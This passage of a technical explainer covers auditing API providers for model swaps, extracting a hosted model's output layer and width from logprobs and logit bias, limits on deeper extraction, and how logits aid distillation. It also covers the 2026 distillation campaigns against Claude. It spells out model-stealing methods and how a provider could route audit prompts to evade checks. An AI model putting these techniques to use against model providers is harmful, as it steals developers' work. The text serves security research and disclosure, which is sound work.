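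Finding these prompts is easy on most models. The researchers send random short prompts three times each and keep any that produce different answers. Five such prompts, with three requests each per check, gave an AUROC of 0.90 on a similar set of altered models and cost $2.20 a year. On 53 commercial endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had started using a newer Mistral model with 14 billion weights to answer requests for one with 7 billion.

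### Checking text against a known model

A customer who suspects that the provider has served a different model from the start has no earlier version to compare with. If the advertised model has public weights, the customer can run it and compute the probabilities that the provider doesn't return. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses these probabilities to measure how surprising each of the provider's responses would be if the advertised model had written it.

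Honest providers choose different temperatures and hidden instructions, which make a whole batch of responses more or less surprising. The auditor adjusts for this by fitting a single temperature to the batch, then counts the responses that still stand out. This can catch a provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests. When a tenth of the responses came from another model, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared honest. But the test never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

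On long responses, detection fell by 62 percentage points when the auditor used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position instead of the full vector.

Bruckner's test also works for closed models, as long as the customer can query a trusted source such as the developer's own interface. It compares the two sources' one-word answers to prompts like "name a random number between 1 and 100". Different models favour different answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. With 600 answers per endpoint, the test can be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of substitutes. If 50 endpoints out of 1,000 served a substitute, the test would flag about 46 of them along with 69 genuine ones, so a failed test is a reason to investigate further.

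Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, since such results can have innocent explanations. This kind of test can recognise a model's ancestry even after further training that would change its subspace, but not reliably, as a documented Llama derivative from NVIDIA looked more like Qwen than Llama.

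| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace, for a model the size of GPT-3.5-turbo | Logprobs and logit bias | About 82 million to set up | $410 |
| Logprob tracking | Top logprobs | 1 an hour | $0.14 a year |
| Tied tokens | Text | 15 an hour | $2.20 a year |
| 50-token responses | Text | 25 an hour | $146 a year |
| Algebra questions | Text | 100 an hour | $332 a year |
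| *API-TAIL* | Text and the advertised model's weights | 200 per check | Under $0.16, plus computing |
| One-word answers | Text and a trusted source | 240 per check | A few cents at most |

A dishonest provider could try to recognise these requests and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this danger for any test that uses unusual prompts. A prompt of just "x", sent every hour, would be easy to spot. Bruckner's questions are harder to filter out because an auditor can keep rewording them.

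### Whether the tests expose trade secrets

Finlayson and colleagues argue that such tests build trust, but a provider could reply that the same logprobs expose its secrets. Outsiders also used the vectors that identify GPT-3.5-turbo to estimate its hidden width and guess its size, and the number format suggests how a provider cuts its costs.

This reply is strong against the subspace test, which needs full vectors, but much weaker against logprob tracking. Tracking needs 5 to 20 logprobs after a one-letter prompt, and a list that short contains little information about the output matrix. The list can reveal the number format, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider that a minor leak. Tracking mainly reveals that the provider has changed something, which customers can reasonably expect to know about a service they pay for.

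For many models, customers can now detect changes without logprobs for about $2 more a year than with them. This weakens the case for logprobs as an accountability tool.

### What remains possible without logprobs

The text-only tests work least well on the newest closed models. Customers can't run these models themselves, so they can't use *API-TAIL*. Those who already use the developer's own interface also lack a more trusted source for comparison, so they can only compare the model with its own past behaviour.

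The tied-token test can check which model a provider is serving, but only if the tester can control the temperature and see the first token the model writes. Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, and couldn't use the method on two that hid their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when they send it requests. Bruckner excluded models that always reason, so it is unknown how well one-word answers would identify them. Customers can still repeat a benchmark and compare scores, but reasoning makes each answer longer and more expensive.

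Logprobs for the final answer would help less with models that produce a hidden reasoning trace than with older models, because the answer's logprobs depend on the trace, which differs from one request to the next. Logprobs for the first token of the trace would avoid this problem, since the model computes them directly from the prompt.

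## Whether probabilities expose a model's weights

An attacker can calculate some of a model's weights from the same full vectors that a customer can use to identify the model. In 2024, with OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrix W of two models that the company was then selling, for about $16 in total.

Most earlier methods for recovering a network's exact weights started at the input and worked only on small, simple networks. Many relied on making tiny changes to the input and measuring the effect on the output, which isn't possible with a language model because its input is a list of tokens. Carlini and colleagues started with the last layer instead.

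### Finding the width and the output matrix

Suppose first that the interface returns every logit. The attacker sends n different prompts, with n somewhat larger than the hidden width d, and stacks the resulting vectors side by side as the columns of a table Q. Each column is W times the hidden vector for that prompt, so

Q = WH

where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. All the columns of Q lie in the model's d-dimensional subspace, so its rank can't exceed d however many prompts the attacker sends.

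The attacker measures the rank with singular value decomposition, which rewrites Q as UΣPᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, Σ contains the singular values (how much each direction contributes to Q), and P contains how much of each direction each prompt uses. In exact arithmetic, d singular values are above zero and the rest are zero. On a real server, rounding makes the rest very small instead, so the attacker sorts all the singular values by size and looks for the sharpest drop from one to the next.

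Pythia 1.4B has a width of 2,048. Carlini and colleagues saw no drop in the singular values with fewer than 2,048 vectors. With slightly more, the number of large singular values stopped growing, and the position of the drop gave the width to within one. The method was also accurate to within one on four of the other five open models they tested, the largest of which was LLaMA 65B. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but which the method measured as 757. At the precision the model normally runs at, its hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions, so the attack correctly measured the width the model uses.

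The same decomposition recovers most of W. Since WH and UΣPᵀ are the same table, multiplying both by P gives

WHP = UΣ

The attacker knows UΣ, which equals WHP, but doesn't know the d-by-d matrix HP, usually called G. The attacker therefore has WG, a linearly transformed version of W.

In the earlier three-token model, W is the single column (1, 2, −1) and the hidden vector is a single number h. Three prompts with h equal to 1, 2 and −0.5 produce logits of (1, 2, −1), (2, 4, −2) and (−0.5, −1, 0.5). The decomposition gives one singular value of 5.61 and two zeros, so the width is 1. It also gives UΣ = (2.29, 4.58, −2.29), which is W multiplied by 2.29. The attacker learns that the second weight is twice the first and the third is the negative of the first, but can't tell that the multiplier is 2.29.

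An attacker who starts from logprobs, with the average subtracted as before, gets W with each column's average removed, which produces the same probabilities.

### Why the transformation stays unknown

More data can't fully remove this ambiguity. In the toy model, doubling W and halving h for every prompt leaves every logit unchanged. In a larger model, replacing W with WS and each hidden vector h with S⁻¹h has the same effect for any d-by-d matrix S that has an inverse, because WSS⁻¹h = Wh. If the earlier layers can be adjusted to produce S⁻¹h instead of h, two models with different output matrices will give identical logits for every prompt.

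Most models scale the hidden vector to a standard length, which limits the possible adjustments because a general S changes that length. A rotation preserves it, and Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of all common designs can absorb a rotation, so nobody can recover W exactly from outputs alone. In principle, an attacker could narrow G down to a rotation by fitting the ellipsoid described in the previous section, leaving about d²/2 unknown numbers instead of d².

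Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, did this for a toy model with a width of 64 and recovered W almost perfectly apart from the rotation. The method is impractical on large models. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that for a model with 70 billion weights, the requests alone would cost more than $16 million at GPT-4-turbo prices, on top of the thousands of years of computation.

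Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible way to find G. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, so it can take only 16 or 256 different values. Almost any wrong guess for G would produce weights that don't fit these values, so checking the fit could in principle reveal the right one. Searching for G this way is NP-hard in general, although particular cases might be easier, and the researchers left the idea to future work.

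For some purposes the attacker doesn't need G, because WG alone determines the model's subspace. The subspace is enough to fill in missing logprobs or test whether an output came from the model.

### Rebuilding full vectors from five logprobs

OpenAI's interface returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users bias the logits of up to 300 tokens at once. By combining these features, a user could rebuild the whole vector of logprobs.

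Let R be a reference token, such as the most likely one, and let i be a token whose logit the attacker wants. The attacker adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it into the top five. The interface then returns these two logprobs:

y_i = z_i + B − L

y_R = z_R − L

Here z is a token's original logit, and L is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials after the bias. The attacker doesn't know L, but it is the same in both lines. Subtracting the first line from the second removes it:

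y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B

so

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the example from the first section, adding 10 to "roof" gave logprobs of −7.001 for "sofa" and −0.001 for "roof". The formula gives −7.001 + 0.001 + 10 = 3, the true difference between their logits. (The paper prints the formula with B subtracted, which would give −17 here and contradicts the paper's own definition of the logprob.)

The attacker can raise four tokens at once and use the fifth place for the reference token, so a full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests. The figure of 20,000 in earlier sections is based on five new tokens per request. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to learn five per request, but it was less accurate and needed more requests in practice because of rounding errors.

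An attacker can reduce the cost of the requests in two ways. First, an attacker who wants only the width needs the logits of slightly more than d tokens from each vector, because a table with that many rows already shows the drop in singular values. Second, the attacker can make one request cover many prompts by giving one token, say "x", such a large bias that the model writes "x x x x" and so on, and giving four other tokens a smaller bias that keeps them in the top five. Each "x" extends the text, so the model computes a new vector at every step and the interface returns four useful logprobs from each.

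The attack also works through much more restricted interfaces. Suppose the interface returns only the top token's logprob, and the only bias it allows is −1. In the four-token example, lowering the logit of "roof" by 1 moves a little probability from "roof" to the other tokens. The logprob of "sofa" rises from −0.4402 to −0.4197. The attacker can calculate from that change that "roof" had a probability of 0.032.

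| What the interface allows | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, with free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only, with a bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, with free choice of bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Each extra bit of precision halves the error. The text-only method searches for the bias at which one token overtakes another, as in the first section, but tests many tokens at once to save requests. It needs about 15 times as many requests as the method with five logprobs but is still accurate.

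### What the attack recovered and what it cost

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two, and they agreed. (Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, published their own guess of 4,096 for GPT-3.5-turbo.)

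The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, leaving out the other three models to protect their weights. To check the result, they chose the G that best matched their matrix to the real one and measured the remaining error, which was typically 0.0005 per weight for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix differed from the real weights of the open models by about 0.02.

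The logprobs also revealed that ada and babbage scale the hidden vector with LayerNorm. Most language models use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. If the attacker subtracts the average logit vector over all prompts from each column of Q, the measured width falls by one for a LayerNorm model and stays the same for an RMSNorm model. It fell by one for both ada and babbage.

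Carlini and colleagues had thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They told the affected providers in December. After the standard 90-day disclosure period, Google limited requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. The researchers waited for both changes before publishing. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

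The changes did not immediately block every attack, and Finlayson and colleagues reported workarounds in 2025. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer accept the requests the 2024 attack used, though an attacker can still find the logits by a slower search.

Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak logits over many requests. Removing temperature from GPT-6 requests would prevent leaks through that setting, whether or not security was the reason for the change.

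Complete token rankings also reveal the weight matrix W approximately, so an attacker may not need the probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues confirmed this on open models, but the method fails when the interface returns too few tokens.

### How much of a model this is

LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so W contains 262 million weights, about 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. G contains 67 million unknown numbers, so the attacker has learned the equivalent of 195 million weights, or 0.3%.

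The output matrix W's share of the weights depends heavily on the model. It is about 16% for Qwen3.5-4B, because that model has a large vocabulary and few weights elsewhere. But W is of little use to a competitor without the rest of the model. It only turns the final hidden vector into scores, and most of the model's knowledge and reasoning is in the layers that compute that vector. A company building its own model also gets an output matrix from its own training.

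The width may be more useful than the matrix, since competitors can use it to estimate a model's size. The estimate is rough, because models with the same width can have very different numbers of weights. OpenAI evidently thought the width was worth protecting, because it let the researchers publish the widths of three models it had since deprecated but not those of GPT-3.5-turbo.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft of this layer, but they considered the result important because it was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model. More than two years later, *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, still uses it as the example of recovering weights from logprobs.

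### Below the last layer

One worry is that someone will extend the attack, layer by layer, to the whole model. An attacker who has WG can also use each full vector of logprobs to recover the final hidden vector, up to the same unknown transformation. These hidden vectors are the output of the layer below, so it might seem that the attacker could repeat the procedure there.

The procedure works on W because multiplying by a matrix is linear, so every output is a mixture of the same d columns. The layers below contain non-linear steps, which break this pattern. The researchers saw no obvious way past these steps in their paper, and their post about it answered "Probably not" to the question of whether an extension could steal the entire model.

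*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover every weight of a simple model that has one attention head, a unit that combines information from different positions in the text.

The model has a vector v and a d-by-d table A. If the input has only one position, attention has nothing to combine, so the output depends only on v and the attacker can find v with d queries. With two positions, the output reveals how the model divides its attention between them, and the attacker can use this split to get a linear equation for one column of A. Each column takes d equations, so the whole table takes d² queries, or about 17 million at a width of d = 4,096.

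An attacker could realistically make that many queries, but the other conditions are unrealistic. The attacker must be able to feed the model any list of real numbers, whereas a customer can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model must also have only one layer. When Bhattamishra and colleagues allowed several attention heads, as large language models have, they found that different weights could produce exactly the same outputs, so no number of queries could identify the original weights without further assumptions.

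Khilar found the same problem in the layer below W. In a toy model with a width of 64, the inputs varied in only 8 dimensions. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table (87.5%) without affecting any output, because those weights only mattered for inputs that never occurred. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also had no effect, so an attacker couldn't determine how many neurons the layer had. Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the outputs don't contain the missing information, so a better technique wouldn't recover it.

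This argument is less reassuring than it sounds. A thief doesn't need weights that never affect the output, and any set of weights that gives the same outputs would be as valuable as the original. A commercial model is protected by the difficulty of finding such a set for a network with many non-linear layers, and Khilar's examples don't measure that difficulty. The examples are also very small, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic designs to future work.

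### Learning the behaviour instead of the weights

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, a December 2025 paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, studies how to reproduce a model's outputs without recovering its weights. It builds on their finding that tables of logits for many histories and futures have approximately low rank. The proof in Golowich and colleagues' earlier paper covered models whose logit rank was exactly low, while the new theorem allows the rank to be only approximately low, as it is in real models.

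The theorem assumes that the attacker can submit any sequence of tokens and receive the logprob of every token in the vocabulary. The algorithm then works roughly as follows:

1. For each position in the text, choose a set of reference histories and a set of test futures, and request the logits for each history followed by each future.
2. To continue a new text, find a weighted mixture of the reference histories whose logits behave like those of the text so far. Use the mixture to calculate the probabilities of the next token.
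3. Compare the mixture's predictions with the real model's logits on newly sampled futures. If they disagree, add a future that exposed the error to the test set and start again.

The process must end eventually because, in a table of rank r, only about r futures per position can add information that the earlier ones did not. To keep small errors from multiplying as the text gets longer, the algorithm recalculates the mixtures for all the earlier positions together at each step.

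When the algorithm finishes, the attacker can generate text with nearly the same probabilities as the original model. The number of requests and the computing time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. This goes further than recovering W, because the attacker's copy closely reproduces all of the model's behavior on texts up to that length.

But the theorem applies only if the approximation's average error in the logits falls quickly as the rank r increases, in proportion to 1/r^C for a large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, an open model, the researchers found that the error fell in proportion to about 1/r^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 2^10, or 1,024. According to the paper, its other assumptions match real models, but the exponent greatly affects whether the method is practical.

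The researchers ran a simplified version of the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes simple children's stories. At a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". This output is far below the standard of a commercial model, but it shows that the method can learn some real language.

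Limited access is the other obstacle. The paper says that many interfaces support queries of this kind, but Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that most return only the top few logprobs. They measured how much probability this hides, using a small Qwen3 model that they had trained further on mathematics problems. With only the top 20 logprobs visible, the remaining tokens held 17.6% of the probability on average, and users could not see how it was divided among them.

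This percentage understates how much the missing tokens matter to the theorem. The theorem's error measure counts all tokens equally, however unlikely they are, and a top-20 list leaves out nearly all of them. Sampling text doesn't recover their probabilities, because very unlikely tokens almost never appear. An attacker who can set logit biases could rebuild the full vectors, but each one would take about 25,000 requests with a vocabulary of 100,000, and the algorithm needs a vector for every combination of history and future it tests.

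## Whether probabilities make a model easier to distil

A competitor can copy much of what a model does through distillation, which means training its own model, the student, on the responses of the original model, the teacher. This requires neither the teacher's weights nor the full vectors that Golowich and colleagues' learning algorithm needs. Text alone is enough, so the commercial case for withholding logprobs depends mainly on how much more efficient they make distillation.

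### Two training objectives

If the teacher returns its whole distribution, the developer can train the student to match it. The usual measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = p_1 ln(p_1/q_1) + p_2 ln(p_2/q_2) + … + p_V ln(p_V/q_V)

Here p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. The KL divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages it over all the positions in a text. In the four-token example, a student that gives each token a probability of 0.25 has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the teacher.

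If the teacher returns only text, the student learns to imitate that text. Its loss at each position is −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls this hard distillation, and calls matching the teacher's distributions soft distillation.

Both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. For the student that gives every token 0.25, the text loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. This is the sum of the KL divergence, 0.44, and the entropy of the teacher's distribution, 0.95. The student can't change the entropy, so lowering one loss lowers the other by the same amount when averaged over enough samples. With unlimited text, a student could in principle learn the teacher's exact probabilities without seeing any of them.

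Soft and hard distillation differ in how much noise the student has to average out. After each prediction, the training software calculates a correction to each of the student's logits, proportional to the target minus the student's probability for that token. In soft distillation the target is the teacher's probability, while in hard distillation it is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for the rest.

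| Token | Correction from the full distribution | Correction if the teacher wrote "sofa" | Correction if the teacher wrote "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | +0.394 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| couch | −0.013 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| floor | −0.163 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| roof | −0.218 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

The student's probability for "couch" is already almost right, but training on a sample of "sofa" lowers it anyway. In about one sample in 31, the teacher writes "roof", and training on that sample moves the student's probabilities strongly in the wrong direction.

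These errors average out slowly. The standard error of a probability estimated from n samples is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so estimating the 0.237 for "couch" with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,800 samples. Estimating the 0.032 for "roof" with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 3,000, whereas one response with logprobs gives both probabilities exactly.

In practice, logprobs should reduce the data needed for distillation by less than a factor of 1,800, because a distiller sends many different prompts instead of repeating one. The student averages out the noise across similar contexts and also learns from the variety. Much of a typical text is also easy to predict, so logprobs add little there. One measure of the noise at a position is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.52 in the toy example. If the teacher gives one token a probability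 of 0.99, the noise is only about 0.02, so the text already contains nearly everything the distribution would. Logprobs help most at positions where the teacher could plausibly have written something else.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls distillation from recorded logits the most data-efficient method when access to the teacher is unrestricted, but doesn't give a figure for how much data it saves. It also describes a common refinement that combines the two losses and raises the temperature of both models, typically to between 2 and 20, before comparing their probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probability for "roof" rises from 0.032 to 0.102, so the less likely tokens have more influence on the student's training. A distiller with the full vector of logprobs can adjust the teacher's temperature afterwards, because the calculation requires only the differences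 between logits, which logprobs preserve.

### Scoring the student's own text

A student model trained only on the teacher's text learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. When the student generates its own text, it makes mistakes and then has to continue from passages unlike any in its training.

On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher computes its own distribution at every position in that text, and the student learns to match it. If the student begins an answer badly, it learns how the teacher would have continued from that beginning. The method uses more computation, which is partly why *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* avoided it.

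In this form of distillation, the student writes the text, so an outsider needs an API that returns logprobs for the tokens in a prompt. OpenAI withdrew that feature in 2023. The outsider could instead look up one token at a time, but a 500-token answer would take 500 requests, and the API would have to continue a half-written reply, which Anthropic and Google no longer offer on recent models. These limits hinder this form of distillation even where logprobs for generated text are available.

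A distiller without access to probabilities can use text-only substitutes, such as having the teacher grade or correct the student's answers and using the grades as rewards in training. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, describes another, in which a separate program learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and the student trains until the program can't. A grade contains much less information than a distribution for every token, but it applies to the whole answer, which is what the distiller ultimately cares about.

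### Different vocabularies

Soft distillation compares probabilities token by token, so it works directly only if both models have the same vocabulary. A student that splits "sofa" into "so" and "fa", as in the earlier example, needs targets of 0.70 and 0.92 in place of the teacher's single 0.644.

The distiller can work these out from the full vector, which includes the 0.056 that the teacher gives to other tokens beginning with "so". With only a short list that omits those tokens, it will calculate 0.644 for "so" and 1 for "fa", and teach the student that no other word can follow. The distiller could instead give its student the teacher's vocabulary, but if it starts from an existing model, it has to replace and retrain the layers that read and write tokens.

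A student can imitate a teacher's text even if the two models have different vocabularies, because the student's software splits the text into the student's tokens. This makes text more attractive to a company copying a rival's model than to one shrinking its own, because a company's own teacher and student usually share a vocabulary.

### Learning from a short list

OpenAI and Google have capped their lists of token probabilities at 20 tokens per position. Developers also use short lists to save space when they distil models they can run themselves. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, list published methods that keep between 10 and 128 tokens. A limit of 20 is within that range, so it doesn't by itself prevent soft distillation.

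Most of these methods rescale the kept probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate the KL divergence on those alone. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this places no limit on how much probability the student gives to the other tokens. With K = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.644 for "sofa" and 0.237 for "couch" become 0.731 and 0.269. A student that gives "sofa" 0.366 and "couch" 0.134, and wrongly gives the remaining 0.5 to "floor" and "roof", has the same rescaled values, so its KL divergence is zero.

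They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, Llama 3.2 1B as the student and K = 256. The teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the list. The student gave them 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on full distributions. Adding the ordinary text loss, as most practical methods do, made the gap about four times smaller. A distiller with true logprobs could also correct for it directly, by subtracting the visible probabilities from 1 to get the total for the hidden tokens and training the student to match that total.

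Researchers disagree about whether short lists do harm in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban cite five studies that found them harmless or helpful, and others that found worse calibration or a measurable loss of accuracy. In one of the less favourable cases, the list held 99.99% of the probability but left out tokens critical to the model's use of software tools. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) found that training on stored top-K logits produced students as good as those trained with the teacher running, and used less memory. In Khanbayov and Kurban's own experiments, shortening the list mattered less than the choice of teacher and student.

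Revealing the rest of the teacher's distribution would take about d values, a threshold that Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed on seven open models. The lists used in the published methods contain 14 to 500 times fewer tokens. A short list can therefore protect the weights and the full vector well but do little to stop someone from training a capable student.

Developers who own the teacher model sometimes do extra work to use its whole distribution. DeepSeek, for instance, stores the teacher's final hidden vectors and rebuilds the full logits from them during training. This suggests that the complete distribution is useful to a company that can get it.

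### How much a top-K list leaves open

Nie and colleagues tried to measure how much a short list hides and how much of the teacher's skill a student can still learn. To measure how much is hidden, they consider an interface that returns the K highest logits without normalising them. The user can compare the visible tokens with each other but doesn't know their total probability. Each hidden token could have any logit up to the lowest one on the list.

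Many distributions fit such a list, and U_K is the largest distance between any two of them. The distance is total variation, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The formula is

U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

where τ is the lowest visible logit and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits.

In the four-token example with K = 2, the user sees logits of 3 for "sofa" and 2 for "couch". The exponentials are 20.09 and 7.39, so Z is 27.47. The two hidden tokens could each have a logit of up to 2, so together they could add up to 2 × 7.39, or 14.78. U_K is then 14.78/(27.47 + 14.78), or 0.35.

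This number comes from the two distributions that are furthest apart. In the first, the hidden tokens have no probability, "sofa" has 0.731 and "couch" has 0.269. In the second, the hidden tokens are as likely as the list allows, so "sofa" has 0.475, and "couch" and the two hidden tokens have 0.175 each. Turning the first into the second means moving 0.35 of the probability from the visible tokens to the hidden ones. No other pair can be further apart, because the ratio between the visible tokens is fixed and only the hidden tokens' share can vary.

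The true hidden tail mass is 0.12, about a third of U_K. OpenAI and Google have returned normalised logprobs, from which users can calculate this figure exactly, so the largest possible distance for those users is 0.12.

The gap is much wider in a real model. On the small Qwen3 model from the previous section, Nie and colleagues found an average U_K of 0.908 at K = 20, while the hidden tail mass was 0.176. U_K is so high because it allows for all 151,916 hidden tokens being as likely as the twentieth. Even if the twentieth had only one hundred-thousandth of the visible weight, the hidden tokens together could have 1.5 times the weight of the visible ones. At K = 100, the average U_K was still 0.809.

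An attacker who knows which base model the teacher came from can narrow this down by assuming a limit on how far further training moved the logits. This reduced U_K at K = 20 to between 0.49 and 0.75, depending on the limit assumed. But some logits had moved a long way, and even the loosest limit was wrong at 21% of positions.

The hidden tail mass is the relevant measure for the logprobs that companies have sold, and U_K greatly overstates the protection in that case. Neither measure predicts how much skill a student model will gain.

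### Skill recovered from lists, logits and text

To measure skill, Nie and colleagues made a teacher by training Qwen3-0.6B's base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then gave several students, all starting from the same base model, different kinds of access to the teacher. They report each student's gain as a share of the teacher's 40.6-point gain, so a student that scored 26.9% had gained 22.9 points, or 56%.

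| What the student learned from | Text used in training | GSM8K score | Share of the added skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | General text | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K logits, simple method | General text | 15.3% | 28% |
| Full logits | General text | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-K logits | Mathematics problems | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits | Mathematics problems | 26.9% | 56% |
| Solutions written by the teacher | Mathematics problems | 43.0% | 96% |
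| Written solutions and logits | Both | 45.7% | 103% |

Giving users only the top-K logits appears to make distillation from logits much harder, but this protection looks pointless because a student can learn even more from the model's text. Students scored 12% with top-K logits, 56% with full logits on the same problems, and 96% with text. A student with no teacher scored 8%.

However, the students in the logit-only rows saw the teacher's probabilities on the prompts but none of its written solutions, while the student in the text row trained on 2,000 worked solutions. The jump from 56% to 96% therefore shows the value of seeing the teacher solve problems. It doesn't show that words teach more than probabilities at the same position. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that someone who can request logits, add a token and repeat the process also gets the teacher's solutions.

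A customer of a commercial interface gets text whether or not it comes with logprobs, so the relevant comparison for the provider is between the last two rows. Adding logits to the written solutions raised the recovery from 96% to 103%, a difference of 2.7 points on the test, or about 13 problems out of 500, averaged over three runs of each method. The student with logits had also trained on additional general text, which could account for some of the difference. The written solutions alone recovered nearly all of the skill, which left almost no room for logits to improve the result. Logits might have helped much more if the student had seen 200 solutions instead of 2,000, but the study didn't vary the number.

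How closely a student matched the teacher's distribution was also a poor guide to how much of the teacher's skill it learned. On general text, the student with full logits closed 97% of the gap between the teacher's distribution and that of the student without a teacher, yet recovered only 15% of the mathematics. The student that used the simple top-K method matched the distribution worse than the one without a teacher, but recovered 28%. One possible reason is that this method made the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely token, so it got that token right more often but matched the rest of the distribution less well.

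The results were different for programming. Nie and colleagues trained another teacher on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, which raised the teacher's score from 2% to 29%. Top-K logits recovered 46% of the improvement and full logits 44%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Text recovered all of the improvement. The advantage of full logits over a short list may therefore be specific to mathematics, or to the training method, which differed between the two tests.

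All of these models had 0.6 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a commercial system, and each student started from the teacher's own base model. This makes copying unusually easy, because the student and teacher differ only in the training the student is meant to recover. When the researchers used a larger teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, students with top-20 lists matched it less well than a student with no teacher, while full logits still helped slightly. They didn't test whether those students gained any skill. A rival company would face a larger gap between student and teacher, and a different vocabulary.

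### What the 2026 campaigns collected

AI companies have published a good deal about actual attempts to copy their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns in which three Chinese companies together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later reports described larger and more specialised campaigns.

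| Campaign | Reported scale | What the operators wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, against Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Written reasoning, grades for training, politically acceptable answers |
| Moonshot AI, against Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, image understanding, later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax, against Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
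| Alibaba, against Claude, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Abilities for its Qwen models |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 2026 | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users | Hidden reasoning traces |

These accounts come from the accusers. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Reuters story that gave the Alibaba figure, published in The Business Times as *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026).

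The distillation campaigns against Claude had to work from text, because Anthropic has never offered logprobs. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which is the text-only substitute for on-policy scoring. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

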